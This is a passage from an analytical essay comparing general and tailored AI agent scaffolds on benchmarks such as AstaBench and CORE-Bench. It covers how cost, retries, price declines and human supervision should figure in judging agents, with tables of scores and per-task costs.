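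The averages also hide where the difference lies. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, give separate scores and costs for four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Asta v0 | ReAct with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding papers | 62.2% at $0.58 | 54.6% at $0.30 |
| Coding and running experiments | 47.6% at $0.19 | 55.0% at $0.35 |
| Analysing data | 33.2% at $0.25 | 30.5% at $0.09 |
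| Whole research projects | 68.8% at $12.57 | 36.1% at $0.49 |
| Average | 53.0% at $3.40 | 44.0% at $0.31 |

Whole research projects account for about eight points of the nine-point gap between Asta v0 and ReAct, and for nearly all of the difference in cost. Without them, Asta v0 would average 47.7% at $0.34 and ReAct 46.7% at $0.25. Scores on whole projects measure the share of steps completed, and no agent completed every step in more than about 5% of projects.

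Ai2's specialised Paper Finder, which only searches for papers, outscored ReAct with GPT-5 on both search benchmarks it attempted, by 39.7% to 26.4% and by 90.7% to 82.7%. The essay's report that ReAct beat Paper Finder on literature tasks by 53% to 21% is misleading, because the 21% counts every literature task Paper Finder wasn't built to attempt as zero.

Some of Ai2's specialised agents did run on the same models as ReAct, which allows fairer comparisons:

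| Task | Model | Specialised agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to scientific questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% at $0.13 | 52.8% at $0.06 |
| Long answers to scientific questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% at $0.39 | 78.3% at $0.39 |
| Long answers to scientific questions | GPT-5 | 85.9% at $1.10 | 79.8% at $0.37 |
| Setting up and running published experiments | GPT-5 | 13.5% at $0.37 | 41.1% at $0.59 |
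| Whole research projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% at $10.64 | 52.5% at $0.75 |
| Harder research projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.2% at $14.49 | 38.9% at $0.84 |

The second row shows the clearest benefit from tailoring, because both agents used the same model and cost the same. The specialised agent's advantage came mainly from better citations. Its lead was larger on research projects, but it cost 14 to 17 times as much there, and ReAct might have done better with a bigger budget. The general agent won easily on published experiments. Tailoring therefore helped with some scientific work and hurt with other work, even within one suite and with the same model.

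### Old specialists and new models

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* makes the strongest claim for general agents. For each of six benchmarks, it compared the highest score of any general agent with the top entry on the benchmark's original leaderboard. General agents matched or beat the specialists on most of the benchmarks.

This comparison doesn't hold the model fixed, so a general agent may have won because it had a newer one. The general agent's score is also the best of at least 15 configurations, selected after the results were known. Suppose 15 agents each have a 70% chance of completing any task, and each attempts 100 tasks. The best score will be about 78% on average, through luck alone. The specialist's score is similarly inflated if it is the best of many leaderboard entries, so it is hard to know which side gains more.

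A more basic problem is that a different general agent can be the best on each benchmark. The creators conclude that a single agent can increasingly handle many kinds of work, but six wins by six different configurations wouldn't show that. A company hoping to replace six tailored agents with one would want to compare the scores of a single configuration, such as the leaderboard's overall winner, with those of the six specialists.

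AstaBench provides a similar comparison with newer models. Ai2 (2026) reran the plain ReAct scaffold in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54.5%, all above Asta v0's 53.0%. GPT-5.5 scored just below Asta v0, at 52.9%.

Within about a year, new models had improved a general scaffold's performance more than Ai2's engineering had improved that of the older models in Asta v0. This matters to anyone deciding whether to build a specialised agent that will soon have to compete with newer models. But the comparison doesn't show how well Asta v0 would do if Ai2 replaced its five models with Claude Opus 4.7. The general agent also lost its price advantage with Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $3.54 per problem, slightly more than Asta v0, although GPT-5.5 cost less than half as much.

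### Why the gap may be narrowing

One explanation is that stronger models need less help. The results on the scientific questions fit this well. The specialised agent led ReAct by 35 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 with GPT-5. The specialised agent's score hardly changed, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because ReAct's score rose.

Rodionov found the same tendency in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. With GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, the tailored scaffold beat the general one by 7 points. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the gap was much larger, between about 18 and 32 points. This range follows from Rodionov's report that scripting restart decisions gained 11 points and closed between 34% and 60% of the gap.

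But the gap between two scores must be small when both are near 100%. With GPT-5.5, the general agent fell 65 points short of a perfect score, and tailoring would have removed between 28% and 50% of that shortfall. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell 9 points short, and tailoring removed about three-quarters of the shortfall. By this measure, tailoring became more useful as the model improved. Which measure matters depends on the job. If each failure has serious consequences, removing most of the few remaining failures matters a lot.

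Since the tailored scaffold supplied no new rules or solutions, it must have helped the model use the information it already had or spend more computation on the task. Useful information does not always raise scores, as another experiment shows. Agents practised on seven tutorial mazes before attempting a maze. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores. It raised GPT-5.6-sol's scores at the second-highest effort setting and had small, mixed effects at the highest.

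General scaffolds have also improved. There is strong evidence of this on CORE-Bench Hard, where Claude Code scored 44 points higher than the leaderboard team's general scaffold when both used the same model, so a stronger model can't explain the lead.

Developers may also be training models to work in particular general scaffolds. Bragg and colleagues found that most of their specialised agents got worse when they switched to GPT-5, while ReAct got better. They suggest that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 for loops like ReAct's. GPT-5's results on published experiments support this idea. It scored 41.1% in ReAct but only 3.6% in Smolagents, which is also a general scaffold, so being general was evidently not enough. The leaderboard team offers a similar explanation for Claude Opus 4.5's success in Claude Code, but also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models,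 may have got in the way.

If this is right, general agents succeed partly because developers train the model to work with a particular scaffold, rather than building a scaffold for a particular job. The agent can still be general, because this training need not involve any particular setting. But its score may fall sharply if a company puts the model in a scaffold it built itself.

Finally, a newer model may have trained on public benchmark tasks that did not exist when the older specialists' models were trained, which could inflate the results from Ai2 and the Open Agent Leaderboard. This doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex CLI but 51% in CORE-Agent, since any memorised answers would have been available in both. Nadgir and colleagues also tested Codex CLI on 19 other tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, which the original benchmark did not cover. GPT-5.4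 at the same setting solved 17 of the 19 (89.5%). This makes prior exposure a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the papers behind those tasks were also public.

Better general scaffolds and a closer fit between model and scaffold best explain the reversal on CORE-Bench. For scientific questions, improvements in the models are the better explanation. None of these explanations implies that tailoring has stopped working. The tailored scaffold still won in Rodionov's October 2026 test, one of the most recent to compare tailored and general scaffolds using the same model.

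### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) did this for three models and three general coding scaffolds, using 65 tasks of making software run faster. The best model beat the worst by 12.7 points, averaged over the scaffolds. The best scaffold led by only 3.3 points, averaged over the models, and that gap could be due to chance. The best scaffold also differed between models. None of the scaffolds was tailored to the benchmark, so the study can't show whether tailoring helps.

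Researchers could extend this design with an older and a current model from at least two developers. Each model would run in four scaffolds: a general one from 2025, a current general one, a tailored one from 2025, and a tailored one that engineers had updated for that model. The updated tailored scaffold is essential because a neglected one would be expected to lose to a general scaffold that a large company improves every week. The engineers should have a fixed amount of time for the updates, and every agent should have the same spending limit per task. Half the tasks should be public, and the other half should be new and private but of the same kind and difficulty.

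The explanations predict different results:

- If stronger models need less help, the updated tailored scaffold should add less to the current models than to the older ones, on both public and private tasks.
- If general scaffolds have improved, the current one should beat its 2025 predecessor even with the older models.
- If developers fit models to their own scaffolds, each model should lose much of its advantage in a rival's general scaffold.
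- If the benchmarks have become familiar, general agents should match tailored ones on the public tasks but fall behind on the private ones.

The test would have to be much larger than most so far. In Nadgir and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and the same share with OpenCode, but it solved 12 of the tasks with only one of the two scaffolds. If results differed that often in a new test, researchers would need about 235 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points, and nearly 1,000 to detect one of 5 points. Running each task several times would reduce these numbers somewhat, because some of the differences come from chance variation between runs.

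## Why should a measure of generality include cost, and which costs count?

An agent's score depends partly on how much its operator spends on each task. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so an agent that fails once may succeed if it tries again. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time, its attempts are independent, and it can use a test to recognize when it has succeeded. The probability that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Allowing five attempts therefore raises the agent's success rate from 30% to about 83% without any improvement in its design.

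Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they care only about finding good designs. If one agent spends ten times as much as another, its higher score may reflect extra attempts. They see no obvious limit to how far retries can raise scores. In their example, AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million. An agent with a large budget can also look more general than its rivals by trying more often in every setting.

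### Simple retries on HumanEval

Kapoor and colleagues tested the argument in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests that the agent can run, and hidden tests determine the score. The team reran three published agents: Reflexion, which has the model write down why its code failed before it tries again; LDB, which debugs the failing program; and LATS, which explores several alternative programs.

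They compared these agents with much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the model up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random on later attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Agent | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
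|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |

Warming did as well as the best complex agent for less than 40% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems.

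Weak baselines had made some agents' gains look larger than they were. LDB's developers reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone and 89.6% when GPT-3.5 debugged GPT-4's code, a gain of nearly 15 points. Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6% for GPT-4 alone and 91.0% with debugging, a gain of 1.4 points.

Retries work unusually well on HumanEval because its problems are easy and it gives the agent tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help more on harder work such as SWE-bench. Extra attempts are less useful when the agent has no tests. An airline's software, for example, has no test to confirm that an agent changed the right booking, and a wrong change may be hard to undo. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, found that taking a majority vote among several answers, or having a model refine its own answer, rarely improved results enough to justify the expense.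 A measure of generality should still control for cost, because spending sometimes raises scores and nobody can tell from the score alone when it has.

Ignoring cost can also hide a decline. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding scaffold Qwen Code with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Success did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. A test of 50 tasks could miss a small improvement, but a leaderboard showing only success rates would not reveal that the scaffold had become much more expensive to run.

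### The frontier of success and cost

A comparison of agents therefore needs two dimensions. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent does at least as well for less money, or better for the same money. These are the top five configurations on the Open Agent Leaderboard in May 2026, with the cost per success added:

| Agent | Success | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
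| OpenAI Solo, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagents, Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

The first four are on the frontier. The last is not, because the same scaffold is just as successful with Gemini 3 Pro at about a sixth of the cost. None of the other 20 configurations scored higher than 62%, so they can be on the frontier only if they cost less than 66 cents a task.

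A company can also combine agents. Suppose it sends 47% of its tasks, chosen at random, to OpenAI Solo and the rest to the Gemini agent. The average cost is $4.36, just under Smolagents' $4.39, and the expected success rate is 67.2%, slightly higher than Smolagents' 66%. Sending 94% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and the rest to the Gemini agent costs about as much as Claude Code and succeeds about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Code.

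On a graph of success against cost, every mixture of two agents lies on the straight line between them. The convex hull is the outer boundary of these lines, and Kapoor and colleagues count an agent as being on the frontier only if it is on this boundary. Under this stricter rule, only OpenAI Solo and the Gemini agent remain from the top five. Smolagents falls about one percentage point below the boundary, which could easily be due to chance, but Claude Code falls five points below it.

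If the company can check results reliably, it can do better than mixing the two agents at random. It can give every task to the Gemini agent first and use OpenAI Solo only for the 38% that fail. The average cost is then about $3.91, and the company completes at least as many tasks as it would with OpenAI Solo alone. That cost is a slight underestimate, because OpenAI Solo probably costs more than its average on the tasks that the Gemini agent fails.

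The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found in 2025 that higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier for one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven. On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, one combination of scaffold and model cost $171 and another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

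The leaderboard's hull also includes a point at zero cost and zero success, because a buyer can always choose not to use an agent. The next point along the hull is therefore the agent with the lowest cost per success.

### What a success costs

Erol and colleagues formalize cost per success as the expected cost of a correct solution. If a model solves a problem with probability R and each attempt costs C, it needs 1/R attempts on average, so the expected cost is C/R. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success.

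The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a correct one. It also applies to only one problem at a time. Suppose the $1 agent always solves half of a company's tasks and never solves the other half. The company still spends $2 for each task completed, but retrying will never complete the rest. Erol and colleagues treat the cost of a problem the agent can't solve as infinite, then cap it at the cost of hiring a human expert.

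With this cap, the best choice of model depends heavily on the task. In early 2025, two-digit addition problems cost about 400 times as much to answer with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the expected cost of a correct answer was $2.85 when o1 was backed by a human expert. It was $15.33 when Llama-3.1-8B had the same backup, because the small model left most of the work to the expert.

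Cost per success is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy a better agent. OpenAI Solo's figure of $11.70 is an average over all its successes, most of which the Gemini agent could have supplied for about a dollar each. The relevant figure is the cost of each additional success:

(8.54 − 0.66) / (0.73 − 0.62) ≈ $72

For 100 tasks, the Gemini agent costs $66 and completes 62, while OpenAI Solo costs $854 and completes 73. A company that chooses OpenAI Solo therefore pays $788 more for 11 more completed tasks, or about $72 each. The Gemini agent is the better choice if a clerk can fix a failed booking for $10, but OpenAI Solo is worth the money if each failure costs the company $500. The $72 estimate is rough, because it would be $53 if the true gap in success rates were 15 percentage points and $113 if it were 7.

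The same reasoning explains why the convex hull matters even to a company that would never assign tasks at random. Suppose a completed task is worth V dollars and a failed one nothing. Among the top five, the Gemini agent gives the best return when V is below about $72, and OpenAI Solo does above that. Neither Smolagents nor Claude Code gives the best return at any value of V.

### Failed runs cost more

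According to *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones. An agent that fails 38% of its tasks would therefore spend between 42% and 49% of its budget on those failures.

The imbalance can be larger in newer models. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks involving documents, images, audio and code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro failed 15.2% of the tasks and used 44.3% of its tokens on them, so an average failure took more than four times as many tokens as an average success.

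Failed runs tend to use more tokens than successful ones, partly because agents fail more often on harder tasks, which take more work whatever the outcome. Difficulty can't fully explain the gap, though, because it also appears when agents attempt the same task. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared many agents on a single software task, and the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median successful one. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the agents, since weak ones could both waste tokens and be likely to fail.

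An operator can save money by stopping long runs early, at the risk of ending some that would have succeeded. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) points out this trade-off and warns against judging an agent by token price, because a weaker model may be cheap per token but need more steps and fail more often.

### When does tailoring pay for itself?

Leaderboards normally report the cost of running an agent but not the cost of building it. This favours tailored agents, because their developers have to pay to prepare them for each new setting.

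Suppose tailoring an agent costs F for each setting and saves s on each task, without changing its success rate. The savings cover the cost of tailoring only after F/s tasks. If an airline pays an engineer $20,000 to tailor an agent, and this lowers the cost of a task from 50 cents to 30 cents, the airline breaks even after 100,000 tasks. At 300 tasks a day, that takes about 11 months. If the airline replaces its booking system every six months and has to repeat the work, it never breaks even.

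The number of settings matters as much as the total workload. With these figures, a company with 400,000 tasks in one setting spends $20,000 on tailoring and saves $80,000. If the same tasks are spread evenly over 40 settings, tailoring still saves $80,000 but costs $800,000. General agents are therefore most valuable where there are many kinds of work and not much of each.

Tailoring may also raise the success rate. If it adds 5 percentage points and a completed task is worth $4, each task brings in another 20 cents on average, and the airline breaks even after 50,000 tasks instead of 100,000. But tailoring can also make each task more expensive. SWE-agent, for example, cost nearly seven times as much per task as mini-SWE-agent for similar success. When s is negative, the airline can't recover F through lower running costs, however many tasks the agent handles.

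Kapoor and colleagues measured a break-even point on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require information from several Wikipedia articles. They started with a standard method that adds worked examples to the prompt. They then ran a search for examples and settings that would keep accuracy high with fewer tokens. With GPT-3.5, the search and related preparation cost $2.71, compared with 3 cents for the standard method, but reduced the cost per question from 0.38 cents to 0.17 cents. The savings cover the extra preparation cost after about 1,275 questions. For Llama-3-70B the figure is 1,332, and the paper's main text gives 1,350 for both models.

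That number is low because it counts only payments for running the models. If an engineer spent one hour on the search at $100 an hour, the break-even point for GPT-3.5 would rise to about 49,000 questions. The experiment compares two tailored agents, so it doesn't show when a tailored agent becomes cheaper than a general one. An untailored prompt was cheaper than either. With Llama-3-70B, it cost 0.19 cents a question and found all the required articles 45% of the time, while the optimised version cost 0.37 cents and did so 60% of the time. Each additional correct result from tailoring therefore cost just over a cent, excluding preparation.

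Automatically tailoring an agent can cost more than it saves. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) had a language model repeatedly design and test new agents for four sets of questions. On two sets, the best design method produced an agent that cost less per correct answer than existing designs, including the cost of designing it, but only after about 15,000 questions. On the other two, the improvement did not repay the design cost, however many questions the agent answered. These agents only answered questions in text, so the figures may not apply to agents that act on a setting such as an airline or a code repository.

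### Falling prices

One objection to measuring cost in dollars is that prices change quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

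The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is new but under 5-fold a year two years later, and it falls faster in mathematics than in games and puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of agents that serve customers or repair software may be falling at a different rate.

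A dollar figure therefore needs a date, but it can still be used to compare agents. If every price fell by the same proportion, the same agents would remain on the frontier. Uneven changes can alter the comparison. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard notes that o3's price had dropped by 80% since its release. If the price of Claude Opus 4.5 also fell by 80% and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed fixed, OpenAI Solo would cost $1.71 a task. Each additional success would then cost less than $10 instead of $72, and Smolagents would join the convex hull.

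Falling prices also weaken the economic case for tailoring. If the cost of running both of the airline's agents fell 13-fold, the saving from tailoring would shrink from 20 cents to 1.5 cents a task. The airline would then need 1.3 million tasks to recover the engineer's $20,000. This assumes engineering costs stay the same, which is less certain now that AI does much of the programming.

### Buyers and scientists need different figures

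Kapoor and colleagues agree that dollars are the wrong unit for some purposes, such as testing whether a new training method works. For these, they recommend controlling for the amount of computation. Scientists need results that stay comparable over time, and a large company may charge less simply because it runs more computers, whatever the quality of its method.

A company choosing an agent wants to know what it will pay, and indirect measures of cost can be misleading. Mistral advertised its Mixtral models by comparing how many parameters (adjustable numbers) each model uses at a time. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

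Even an accurate cost figure can mislead buyers if they use the model differently from how the benchmark does. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels. Kapoor and colleagues compared a model that reads the entire novel with one that first retrieves a few relevant passages, and both answered about 68% of the questions correctly. Retrieval cost about half as much on the benchmark, which asks all the questions about a novel at once. But a single question about a new novel would cost about $0.05 with retrieval, compared with $1.12 for reading the whole book.

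### Can an agent be general but uneconomic?

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* goes further than asking for costs to be reported and claims that a ruinously expensive system is not general in any sense that matters. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* similarly treats efficiency as part of intelligence and plots each system's score against its cost per task.

Building price into the definition of generality is a problem because prices can change while the agent stays the same. If Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus 4.5 tomorrow, an agent using it would still succeed and fail in the same settings. It would be odd to say that the agent had become more general. It makes more sense to say that it had become more useful, and to call an agent that works everywhere at great expense general but uneconomic.

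Some limit on resources is still necessary. Given enough attempts and a reliable test of success, even a very poor agent could eventually solve many tasks in many settings, just as random typing would eventually produce a working program. A claim that an agent is general means little unless it specifies the resources the agent was allowed to use. The resource limit is therefore one of the conditions of the measurement, even if it is not part of what "general" means.

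### Tokens, budgets or two numbers

Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts along with the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Token counts alone can't replace dollar costs, because a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but for only one when measured by dollars.

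Token counts are more informative about how agents work. On the 43 tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark that require working out a strategy, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28. With the same scaffold and tools, GPT-6 Astra averaged 934,000 tokens a task and Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 4.85 million, about five times as many. These totals don't show which model is cheaper, because the models' prices per token differ and the totals include repeated text, for which providers often charge less.

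Another option is to give every agent the same budget, so that buying more attempts is no longer an advantage. ARC Prize does this in its public competition, where an entry may use $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. But the choice of budget can change which agent wins. Among the Open Agent Leaderboard's top five, the Gemini agent would win with an average limit of $1 a task, and OpenAI Solo would win with a limit of $10. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by plotting how many tasks an agent completes at each level of spending. Readers can then choose their own budget, although an agent might behave differently if it knew the limit in advance.

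The simplest approach is to report success and cost as two separate numbers, because a single ratio can favour an agent that rarely succeeds. An agent that costs 5 cents per task and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost per success of 50 cents, less than half that of the Gemini agent.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* keeps cost separate from success rate by calculating cost only from runs that completed the task, so an agent that never succeeded has no cost figure. This measures the cost of a finished job, but it would make an agent with many expensive failures look cheap, so the paper also reports the cost of failures. The average over all runs is more useful to a buyer, who pays for the failures too.

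These approaches work best together. Readers can calculate a frontier, a cost per success or a result at a fixed budget if a leaderboard publishes the outcome, token counts, dollar cost, date and spending limit of every run. Entries for tailored agents also need an estimate of what the tailoring cost, which developers rarely publish.

### Time and human supervision

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) counts elapsed time and human attention as costs alongside money. Human attention includes the time people spend clarifying requests and reviewing results. Elapsed time does not always rise in proportion to monetary cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones but took about four times as long. A customer waiting to change a flight would care more about the extra time than the extra money.

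Running time is hard to measure fairly because it depends on how busy the provider's computers are. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team does not publish running times because it runs hundreds of tests in parallel and often has to wait when it reaches a provider's usage limits.

Supervision can easily cost more than the agent. If an employee paid $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each result, that adds $2.50 to every task, nearly four times what the Gemini agent costs to run. OpenAI Solo's cost per success is 11 times the Gemini agent's if supervision is excluded, but only about three times if it is included.

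Most agent benchmarks give the agent no human help. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can underestimate how useful agents are, and cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Including people would make tests slower and more expensive, and the results would depend on their skill as well as the agent's.
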